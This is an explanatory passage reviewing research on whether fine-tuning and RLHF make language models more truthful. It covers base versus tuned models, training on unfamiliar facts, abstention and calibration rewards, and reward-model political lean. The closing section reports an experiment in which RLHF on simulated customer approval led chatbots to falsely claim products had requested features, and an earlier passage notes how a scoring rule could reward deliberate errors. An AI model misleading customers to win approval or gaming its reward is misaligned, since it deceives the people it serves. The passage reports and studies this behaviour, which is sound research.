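One token can also introduce an error. When asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, the tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct began its answer with "No", which was wrong. The base model, given a suitable prompt, correctly gave the new name, Meta.

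*The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the token count for maths and reasoning tasks. Supervised tuning shifted a broad range of tokens, many of them words from task descriptions such as "requested" and "allowed". Reinforcement learning shifted tokens more selectively, and the paper argues that it corrected those that mattered most for the reasoning. Tuning can therefore shift few tokens and still change correctness a lot.

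### Prompted base models as a control

If tuning adds only a style, showing a base model that style in a prompt should work as well as tuning. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt containing general instructions and three questions with polished answers. GPT-4 rated the factual accuracy of answers to 800 prompts on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Base, plain template | Base with URIAL | Tuned |
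|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.50 | 4.29 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |

The prompted base models did about as well as the tuned ones. But URIAL teaches more than style, since its prompt includes instructions to be honest and avoid fake content. GPT-4 may also have rated polished answers as more factual than they were. The base Llama-2-7B scored only 3.56 when given examples in a plainer style without those instructions.

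*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) found that the same prompt closed only part of the factuality gap between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B on controversial questions, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark. GPT-4 rated the factuality of the base model at 2.30, the prompted base model at 3.64 and the chat model at 4.26. On open-ended requests for advice and suggestions, prompting nearly closed the gap, with the prompted model at 4.56 and the chat model at 4.62.

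Lake and colleagues also tried to prompt base models to reproduce the tuned models' answers. The best prompts included a summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question. With these prompts, the base model's answers to the open-ended requests resembled the chat model's about as closely as the chat model's answers resembled one another. The researchers take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The result shows that the base model can write such answers, but the summary had already supplied their main content. If a base model could answer with either a fact or a misconception, a prompt that includes the fact can't test which one the model would give unaided.

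TruthfulQA is a harder test for a prompted base model because it covers many popular misconceptions. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measured the share of answers that were both true and informative.

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 34% | 23% |
| Base with URIAL | 41% | 50% |
| Base tuned with the LIMA method | 42% | 51% |
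| Base with adjusted output layer | 66% | 55% |
| Chat | 68% | 71% |

On questions about misconceptions, URIAL achieved only about a fifth of the chat model's improvement at 7 billion parameters and just over half at 13 billion, which is evidence against the view that tuning changes only style. Lin and colleagues' results probably differ because most everyday requests don't steer a model towards a particular falsehood, so a good format is enough to get a mostly accurate answer.

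The adjusted output layer did better. This layer turns the network's final internal state into a score for every possible token. Chen and colleagues left the rest of the base model unchanged and trained the layer to copy the chat model's token probabilities. They call what the layer learned "superficial knowledge", because it can restyle tokens but can't change how the network relates them to one another.

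Tuning that changes only the last layer can still bias a model towards true statements, not just change its style. If the base model's final hidden state already differs between true and false continuations, a new output layer can learn to favour the true ones.

Some improvements required changes deeper in the network. In one maths problem, a customer spends $204, $160 and $330 on pastries. The base model with the adjusted layer set out the steps much as the chat model did, but gave a total of $894 instead of the chat model's correct answer of $694. On the maths benchmark as a whole, the adjusted layer gave the 7-billion-parameter model about half of the chat version's improvement.

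### Gains from more examples

If tuning only taught a format, its benefits should level off after a few examples. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples and found that accuracy on maths, coding, instruction following and two-step questions kept rising. It followed a power law, in which accuracy P grows with the number of examples D as

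P ∝ D^(1/b).

If b were 4, for instance, sixteen times as many examples would double the accuracy. On the maths problems and two-step questions, formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling.

They also tested whether models could use facts missing from pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked about the event directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a further step, such as naming that artist's father. They compared the base model with a version tuned on older two-step questions, then supplied the events either through further training or in the prompt.

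| How the model got the events | Base: direct / two-step | Tuned: direct / two-step |
|---|---|---|
| Not supplied | 8% / 12% | 32% / 27% |
| Further training | 65% / 37% | 81% / 55% |
| In the prompt | 49% / 34% | 86% / 71% |

These results contradict the strict claim that models learn facts only in pretraining. They also show that earlier tuning helped the model to use new information. Part of the difference is probably due to format, because the base model answered only 49% of the direct questions even with the relevant event in its prompt. It had the information in those cases, but may not have treated the text as a question to answer. The experiment used only supervised tuning, so it doesn't show what RLHF would do.

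Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defend the hypothesis by redefining it. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the complexity as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least δ.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model lets a short program achieve many otherwise complex tasks. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers report the shortest ones they found. One program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the base Olmo 3 32B model's score on school maths problems from below 30% to 72.2%.

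They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a higher target score may need a longer program, so continued improvement doesn't refute the hypothesis. That is fair, but they don't say how short a program has to be for tuning to count as superficial. Without a limit, it is hard to see what result would refute the new version of the hypothesis.

A program of 4,358 bits has about one bit for each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, far too little to store the answers. But the instruction "Give the true answer" takes only 160 bits as plain text. If a model already represents which statements are true, a very small change could make it favour them. Evidence that tuning adds little information therefore counts against the idea that tuning teaches many new facts, but not against the idea that it makes models favour true statements.

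Laubrock found that tuning helped when a model wasn't using information it had about whether statements were true, and did little when that information was missing. His measure of sensitivity is zero when a model's answers don't distinguish true statements from false ones, and negative when they tend to reverse them. The highest possible score was 4.54. On ordinary statements about varied facts, tuning raised the OLMo 2 model's score only from 1.79 to 1.84, and probes of its internal states found little information that its answers weren't already using. On negated statements, where probes did far better than the answers, tuning raised OLMo 2's score from 0.80 to 3.10 and that of another model, Apertus, from −0.88 to the maximum.

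Laubrock also combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of the other. For negated statements, the improvement depended mainly on layers 9 to 16 of 32, so tuning changed more than the final choice of words.

In another experiment, he separated format from content. He tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations plus 2,000 questions about whether a person or an AI had written a news text. He gave one version correct labels and another random ones, so both learned the same answer format. On newspaper texts from a different AI model, sensitivity was 2.18 with correct labels and −0.06 with random ones, so the correct labels had taught the model which answer to give. On short chat messages, however, the same training lowered sensitivity to −0.58, apparently because the clues that work for news are misleading for chats. The output-bias reading predicts this limited transfer.

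### Losing the ability to predict text

A tuned model still generates text token by token, consistent with the output-bias reading, but it gets worse at predicting what people write. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the perplexity of Llama 2 and OLMo base models with that of versions tuned using human preferences. Perplexity is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. A model that always gives it a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

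The tuned models had higher perplexity than the base models on web pages, scientific papers and news and, more surprisingly, on instruction and chat data similar to the text used in tuning. The researchers then trained both versions further on each kind of text, and the tuned models still did worse. A little more training therefore doesn't remove the loss, though longer training might.

The tuned models were very good at predicting their own text. When they continued their own answers, their most probable token had an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with less than 70% for base models. On text written by people, they were slightly less certain than the base models by one measure. Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that being able to predict what it will write later helps a model write a long, coherent answer.

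Tuning also changes writing style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and tuned models the same human-written openings to continue. The tuned models' continuations were less similar to human text than the base models', and the more accurate AI detectors flagged them much more often.

A model that favours truth over what people commonly write must predict their writing somewhat less well. Suppose half of all texts on a subject repeat a misconception and half state the fact. A model that gives each version a probability of 50% needs an average of one bit to encode which version comes next, while a model that gives the fact 90% needs about 1.74 bits. But a model that gives the misconception 90% also needs about 1.74 bits, so higher perplexity alone can't show whether tuning has favoured truth, falsehood or a certain tone.

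Predicting people's behaviour separates truth from prediction more clearly, because people make mistakes. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. In one task, participants pressed one key if a word existed in English and another if it didn't. One participant answered that "seaplane" wasn't a word. To match that response, a model has to predict the wrong answer.

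Binz and colleagues measured how much probability models gave to each participant's responses. Tuned models did worse than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average effect was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models, which is small by the usual conventions. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people's responses.

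The gap was largest in language and reasoning experiments. For reasoning, Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture people's biases and shortcuts, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. If so, this training makes the models more truthful but worse at predicting what people say. Sharpening alone doesn't explain the worse predictions, because the tuned models' top predictions also matched people's responses less often.

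Further training can make a model better at predicting people. Centaur, a model tuned on records from earlier psychology experiments, predicted responses in new tasks better than the same model did before tuning, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Its developers had trained it to predict what participants would do, including their mistakes.

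## Training experiments that try to teach factuality

Developers can also train a model on answers they have checked for truth, but in several experiments this made the model less truthful.

### Why true examples can teach guessing

Suppose a contractor writes example answers for instruction tuning and looks up every fact. One answer gives Einstein's birthplace, which the base model has seen many times, and another gives an obscure painter's, which it has never seen. Training on the Einstein answer makes the model more likely to state a fact it has already learned, but training on the painter answer makes it more likely to name a town when it hasn't learned which town is right. Even though every example was true, the model will mostly be wrong if it then names towns for other obscure painters.

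Contractors who write example answers can't easily avoid teaching a model to be overconfident. The forum post *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* points out that they only need to know the truth to write a true answer, but they need to know what the model knows to put "I don't know" in the right places. The post also suggests a second cause of overconfidence. In pretraining, every text comes from outside the model, so an expert's claim about an unfamiliar subject is useful evidence about what comes next. When the model generates the text, the claim may be invented, but the model still continues as though an expert had written it. Tuning a model to write like an expert would make this worse. The post reports no experiment, though the idea fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that tuned models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own.

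Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the first idea into a testable hypothesis. They propose that a model learns a single default response for all the questions it can't answer. If sᵢ is the target answer or reward for unfamiliar example i, and L is the training loss, the default is the distribution P over responses that minimises

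Σ L(P, sᵢ),

summed over the unfamiliar examples. In supervised tuning, this is simply the mix of answers that those examples contain.

In one experiment, researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU in two ways. For the first model, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. For the second, the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as the answer. Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

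One experiment compared three sets of training labels on TriviaQA. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar examples "I don't know", the model increasingly abstained instead. A third model, trained with just as many "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So to teach a model to abstain when a question is unfamiliar, the labels have to match what that particular model has learned.

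Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. The model earned 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options scored −1.75 on average. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored zero, it abstained. All-or-nothing grading creates this same incentive to guess, and the experiments show its effect on a trained model. However, the test questions came from the same sets as the training questions, so the experiments don't show whether the model would also abstain on other tasks.

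### Tuning on new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured how much harm comes from training a model on unfamiliar facts. They used a base version of Google's PaLM 2 and questions generated from Wikidata. To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different prompts and collected 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

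The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no damage, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy on test questions had dropped. A linear formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

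where k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the training set therefore costs about 0.8 percentage points.

On seven types of question absent from training, known facts in the tuning data still helped and unknown ones still did harm, with coefficients of 3.2 and −3.0, but both effects were less than half their original strength. Tuning on where places are located, for example, can affect answers about who founded a company.

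Which known facts a model was tuned on also mattered. A model tuned only on facts it always got right scored 60.1% on test questions it had answered correctly some of the time before tuning. A model tuned on facts it sometimes got right scored 69.9% on the same questions, and did about as well as the first model on the easiest ones. The two models had learned the same short-answer format, so the difference is hard to explain if tuning teaches only format. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models learn most facts in pretraining, but that tuning affects how well they use them.

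Relabelling also helped here. The researchers took a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers for those facts with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per hundred questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the model tuned on the original answers. If that model had skipped the same number of questions at random, it would have kept only about 25 of its right answers. The relabelled model therefore abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

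### Guessing or forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues thought that their model had learned a habit of answering beyond its knowledge. Zorik Gekhman, the study's first author, later co-wrote *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence for another explanation. It argues that new facts interfere with the storage of similar old ones.

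They repeated the earlier experiment, mainly on a small Qwen model, and accuracy on facts the model had reliably known fell by about 15 points. Then they invented new facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". If tuning taught a general habit of guessing, both kinds should do similar harm, because the model knew nothing about either. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts with each kind of name, including two kinds that were partly random. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the base model's internal representations of the new names and of real cities.

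| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two name tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One name token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

When the model was trained on a million new facts, its score fell by 39 points if the facts used realistic names and by at most 4 points if they used random identifiers. It learned all the new facts in both cases. Limited storage space can't explain the difference either, since the number of facts was the same.

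A simple model of memory explains the pattern. Let k be the network's internal representation of a place and u the output direction for a country. To first order, a training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of Greece as an answer for Milan by

η ⟨u_Greece, u_Greece − ū⟩ ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩,

where η is the learning rate, the angle brackets are dot products, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The more alike the two places look to the network, the further Milan moves towards Greece.

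A habit of guessing might also spread further between similar names, so the table alone isn't conclusive. Better evidence comes from self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy, much as the penalty in RLHF does. With this penalty the model still learned thousands of answers it hadn't known, nearly as many as without it, while its accuracy on facts it already knew fell only about 2 points from its peak.

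The two explanations partly concern different questions. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before tuning. Kang and colleagues mostly studied what a model does when it never knew the answer. Interference can't explain why their model abstained on unfamiliar questions only when the labels matched its knowledge. Ordinary instruction tuning could cause both problems.

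Kaplan and colleagues also tested tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-tuning dataset. Standard tuning lowered accuracy on a set of facts from 82.0% to 79.5%, whereas self-distillation raised it to 85.2%. Updating only the network's attention layers, a method that barely taught new facts in the earlier experiment, raised it to 86.0%. Judges preferred the self-distilled model's answers slightly more often than the standard model's, so better recall did not make the model worse at following instructions.

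*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the unfamiliar facts in the examples but discourages the model from becoming very sure of them. It marks facts that have weak support and adds a penalty proportional to −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the token in the example answer. The penalty is more than three times as large at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.5. It applies only if the token is already the model's first choice and would remain so at a lower probability, so it reduces confidence without favouring a different fact. The method improved average scores on factual tests over ordinary supervised tuning, but setting the penalty too high harmed general ability. The tests on PopQA and TriviaQA supplied five retrieved passages with each question, so they measured the use of supplied text as well as recall.

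### Rewarding true statements in long answers

A contractor can't just write "I don't know" in place of a long answer, because a model may have learned some facts about a person but not others. Researchers have instead rewarded models for the share of true claims in their answers. They often measure this share with FActScore, which automatically splits a text into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia.

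In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) first tested whether better training text leads to more accurate biographies. They had a base Llama 2 7B write biographies with and without retrieved passages, then tuned copies of the model on each set.

| Version | Claims that were correct |
|---|---|
| Base | 39.1% |
| Base with retrieved passages | 55.4% |
| SFT on the base model's own biographies | 37.9% |
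| SFT on the biographies written with passages | 35.7% |
| DPO, preferring the more accurate of the model's own biographies | 41.6% |
| DPO, preferring biographies written with passages to the model's own | 23.5% |

Models trained on the more accurate text were less accurate, and the one trained with DPO was by far the worst. In its training pairs, the preferred answer always contained information from outside the model. The tuned model could imitate the level of detail but not the research behind it, and its wrong claims rose from 22 to 35 per biography while its correct ones fell slightly. Training pairs made from two of the model's own biographies avoid this problem, because the model can produce both.

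They then tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on general instructions. Given examples in a prompt, the base model wrote biographies that were 53.1% correct. Instruction tuning on human answers lowered this to 44.7%, and DPO for following instructions lowered it again to 42.3%. The DPO model's biographies were 22% longer than the instruction-tuned model's, with 24.6 correct claims instead of 21.1 and 35.0 wrong ones instead of 26.8. On another set of factual instructions, however, DPO raised the share of correct claims from 38.6% to 41.6%.

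For instructions that call for facts, FLAME replaces the human answers used in instruction tuning with the base model's own, then adds pairs to preference training in which the preferred answer has more claims supported by retrieved text. This raised accuracy on biographies to 47.9%, 5.6 points above standard training, and the model followed instructions about as well. No tuned version matched the base model's 53.1%, but part of that gap may be due to length, since the base model made about 29 claims per biography and the final tuned model made 54.

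A reward model can lack the knowledge to judge a claim. Kang and colleagues trained one on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, and it scored unfamiliar claims far too high. They trained a second on text written by Llama 2 7B, which was also the reward model's base model. In that text, claims unfamiliar to the reward model were mostly false, so it learned to give them low scores. Language models trained by reinforcement learning with the second reward model made about as many true claims as those trained with the first, and many fewer false ones.

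In the paper's examples, the model trained with the cautious reward reduced errors by leaving out details it was likely to get wrong. When asked for the premise of the film *The Whales of August*, the supervised model named a fictional town and gave the sisters' names. The model trained with the cautious reward wrote only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of choosing the preferred response for DPO. One used FActScore, and the other used no outside source. In the second, a program turned each claim in a response into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and had a Llama model answer it 20 times. If 70% of the answers are 1955 and 30% are 1953, the claim scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, the chance that two answers picked at random agree. The response with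 the higher average score across its claims became the preferred one.

They trained 7-billion-parameter models on biographies of 288 people and questions about 150 medical conditions, and tested them on other people and conditions.

| Llama 2 version | Biographies, correct | Medical answers, correct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the task | 68.7% | 62.7% |
| SFT, then DPO with the self-agreement score | 79.7% | 71.0% |
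| SFT, then DPO with FActScore | 88.0% | 80.9% |
| Chat | 77.4% | 61.9% |
| Chat, then DPO with FActScore on the same task | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat, then DPO with FActScore on the other task | 79.6% | 63.5% |

The paper reports that the best version cut Llama-2-Chat's error rate by 53% on biographies and 50% on medical questions. The medical figure matches the table, but the table shows the biography error rate falling from 22.6% to 12.0%, a reduction of 47%. The new rate is 53% of the old one. The comparison also favours the new method because its model was trained on this kind of task, while Llama-2-Chat is a general assistant.

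The version trained on self-agreement is more surprising, because its reward never depended on whether a claim was true. Agreement between a model's answers is evidence of truth only where the model is reasonably calibrated, and training on it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. On biographies, this training mainly led the model to leave claims out. Wrong claims fell from 6.5 to 3.7 per answer, and correct ones fell from 13.5 to 12.7. FActScore training also raised the number of correct claims, to 19.3.

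### Whether the gains transfer

A model that favours true statements in biographies may only have learned to write safer biographies, so results on other tasks matter more. The last row of the table above is a small test of this, and less than half of the improvement carried over from one task to the other. A chat model trained on medical answers improved by 2.2 points on biographies, compared with 4.7 points when it was trained on biographies. When trained on biographies, it improved by 1.6 points on medical answers, compared with 4.8 points when it was trained on medical answers.

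Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, ran a broader test. They trained two chat models on biographies with about 2,700 preference pairs each, using DPO and four related methods, then tested them on three other tasks. One called for long answers on various subjects. Another contained false premises, such as asking why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his was the prize for 1921. The third consisted of short factual questions. These are the results for DPO:

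| Test | Llama 2 7B, before → after | Llama 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1% → 87.4% | 86.4% → 91.9% |
| Long answers on other subjects | 60.4% → 62.4% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| False premises | 23.0% → 36.2% | 82.9% → 56.0% |
| Short factual questions | 68.1% → 65.1% | 74.3% → 70.2% |

Yuan and colleagues describe the gains and losses on other tasks as minimal. That is fair for the averages, but results on questions with false premises changed a lot. Llama 2 got better at these questions with all five methods, and Llama 3 got much worse with four of them. Accuracy on short questions fell in all ten runs, by up to 18 points.

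They blame the poor transfer on training having changed the models too little. In long answers on other subjects, it had shifted less than a third as many tokens as in biographies. That could explain the small gains on the long answers, but it hardly explains the 27-point drop on questions with false premises. Perhaps training on biographies made Llama 3 more likely to write about whatever a question mentioned without checking whether the question made sense.

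To address this, the researchers added about 2,000 pairs about single facts. They asked the model several times whether a statement was true, kept the statements on which its answers contradicted one another, and marked the correct verdict as the preferred answer. With DPO, the added pairs raised Llama 3's score to 67.3% on false premises and 77.3% on short questions. When the researchers instead gave Llama 2 more pairs of the original kind, its accuracy on short questions dropped sharply.

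These results fit the output-bias reading, which predicts gains mostly on questions like those in training. If the training had taught the models to aim for truth in general, they should not have written better biographies but given worse answers to short questions about facts they could already recall. But the evidence comes only from small models and a few thousand pairs from one kind of task, and more varied training might do better.

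### Rewards for abstaining and for honest confidence

More recently, *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored abstentions separately from wrong answers, giving a right answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. It used a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, in which a model answers the same question several times and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If one answer is wrong and another abstains, a reward given only for right answers scores them the same, so training favours neither over the other. The three-way reward favours abstaining over the wrong answer, but if the group also contains enough right answers to raise the average above zero, training discourages abstaining too.

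The table shows averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four question sets, without retrieved documents.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| SFT with "I don't know" for unknown facts | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Reward only for right answers | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
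| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The supervised model with "I don't know" labels abstained almost as often as the model with the three-way reward, but it was no more accurate than the untuned model on the questions it answered, so it had not learned which questions to abstain on. A Qwen model and Gekhman and colleagues' PaLM 2 abstained more selectively when trained with the same method, so the result depends on the model and data. With the three-way reward, Llama gave almost as many right answers as before and fewer than half as many wrong ones.

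When the models could use retrieved documents, the three-way reward also raised Llama's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4%, and wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%. The improvement appeared on all four question sets, but they all consist of short-answer factual questions. The results are therefore weaker evidence about transfer than a test on biographies or questions with false premises would be.

A fixed reward for abstaining can also teach a model to abstain on questions it can sometimes answer. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups of sampled responses containing only wrong answers and abstentions dominate what a model learns about when to abstain. Such a group doesn't always mean that the model lacks the fact, since a model that answers correctly one time in five will still give eight wrong answers in a row about 17% of the time. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer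 In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

Another approach is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which gives a reward of

z − (c − z)²,

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

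p² − (c − p)².

For any given answer, the model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% and 0.24 when it states 95%. When confidence is stated accurately, the average reward also rises with the chance of being right, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

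*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, like the squared one, would reward honest confidence, but it could score deliberate errors above honest answers. If a model states 50% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, it averages 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, under the logarithmic penalty. It would do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which scores zero. Under the squared penalty, the honest answer averages 0.25 and the deliberate error still scores zero.

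RLCR substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy high, both on tasks like those in training and on different ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. RLCR's improvement transferred better than what Yuan and colleagues found, but it was in a different skill. A model can learn to report its uncertainty on new subjects without becoming more likely to give true answers about them.

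*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the model learns only from the confidence levels it states during training. If it states 95% every time, training provides no comparison with a lower figure.

### Political lean in reward models trained on truth

If a reward model learned only to prefer true statements, it should have no general preference between the political left and right on matters of value. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other language models. They then used the reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements,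 matched by topic and kept as similar as possible in style and length.

The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. Reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also scored left-leaning statements higher, but that could reflect their raters' politics. At most about 2% of the material in the truth datasets was political, and Fulay and colleagues had removed what they found.

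They also checked whether the models had learned a superficial cue, such as more frequent negations in both false and right-leaning statements. A very simple model based on short word sequences showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, so wording may explain the result for that dataset. The simple model showed no such lean on the other three datasets.

Factual accuracy is unlikely to fully explain why the reward models favoured left-leaning statements, though some political statements make factual claims and a model might score one side higher because more of its claims are true. The preference was strongest on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and the models preferred right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty. They may instead have learned something that correlates with truth in the training data, such as resemblance to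 the writing of scientists or encyclopaedia editors, and applied it to questions with no factual answer. Fulay and colleagues accept that their models may have learned features of the datasets rather than truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein raised the same problem about probes. The result for reward models is more worrying in practice because developers use them to train language models. A language model trained this way might become more accurate about science but also acquire an unintended political lean. Fulay and colleagues tested only the reward models, so they did not measure how much of the lean a language model would acquire.

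## Experiments in which approval and truth conflict

Training on a reward that correlates with truth will produce true answers as long as the correlation holds. Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution, and none of them does. A false answer would please the customer more than the true one. If tuning changes only style, the chatbot should give the same answer as before in a nicer tone. If tuning biases output towards whatever earned approval, the chatbot should start recommending one of the televisions. If tuning has made truth an aim, the chatbot should say that none of them has 8K resolution.

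### The marketplace experiment

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in almost exactly this situation. Its title uses Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for truth. The chatbots were versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B that much the same team had trained for an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The human feedback in that training was simulated by a larger Llama model, which played the customer. It compared conversations by how satisfied the customer was at the end, before learning whether the product had the feature the customer wanted.

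In each of 1,200 scenarios the chatbot saw a list of features for three products, and the customer saw only the prices and asked about one feature. The researchers made three versions of every scenario. The cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. Another language model then judged what the chatbot had told the customer about that product. These are the results for Llama-3-8B, before and after RLHF:

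| Cheapest product | Chatbot claims it has the feature | Chatbot is uncertain | Chatbot claims it lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The share of claims that matched the chatbot's information fell from about 71% to 44%. Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way.

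To measure how far the claims depended on the facts, Liang and colleagues used a statistic called Cramér's V. For a table with three rows and three columns, it is

V = √(χ² / 2n),

where n is the number of scenarios. To find χ², take the difference between the count in each cell and the count you would expect if claims had nothing to do with facts. Square it, divide by the expected count, and add up the results for all nine cells. V is 0 if the claims don't depend on the facts at all and 1 if the facts settle every claim. Before RLHF, 40% of all claims were positive, but only 12% of claims about products that lacked the feature. Afterwards the two figures were 83% and 68%, so the facts made much less difference. V fell from 0.575 to 0.269. A chatbot that lied every time would also score 1, so V means little without the table.

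The training seems to have rewarded positive claims whether or not they were true, rather than rewarding lies in particular. Under the formula for how rewards change probabilities, giving true and false positive claims the same bonus raises their odds by the same factor in all three rows. A factor of 16 would turn the starting rates of 87.5%, 20.9% and 11.8% into 99%, 81% and 68%, close to the actual rates of 98%, 85% and 68%. The comparison is rough because each rate is an average over many scenarios.

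Liang and colleagues also measured what the model believed separately from what it claimed. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and used the probability of the first token of its answer as its degree of belief. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. It is close to 0 for a model that honestly reports mistaken beliefs, and also for one that consistently says the opposite of what it believes. It is close to 1 if claims have little to do with beliefs. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, and positive claims became much more common even where the model thought the feature unlikely. The researchers conclude that the model had not become confused about the facts so much as uncommitted to reporting them.

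This is good evidence that tuning can separate what a model tells people from information it still has. It is weaker evidence about what the model believes, because the multiple-choice answer is an output too, and training on sales conversations may not have carried over to exam-style questions. The facts were also in the prompt, so the experiment tested whether the model passed on supplied information, not whether it recalled facts from its weights.

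The index can also mislead when the facts don't vary. GPT-4o scored 0.987 on another test, but every scenario in that test had bad news to report. An honest model would believe and report the bad news every time, so neither its beliefs nor its statements would vary, and no correlation between them could be calculated.

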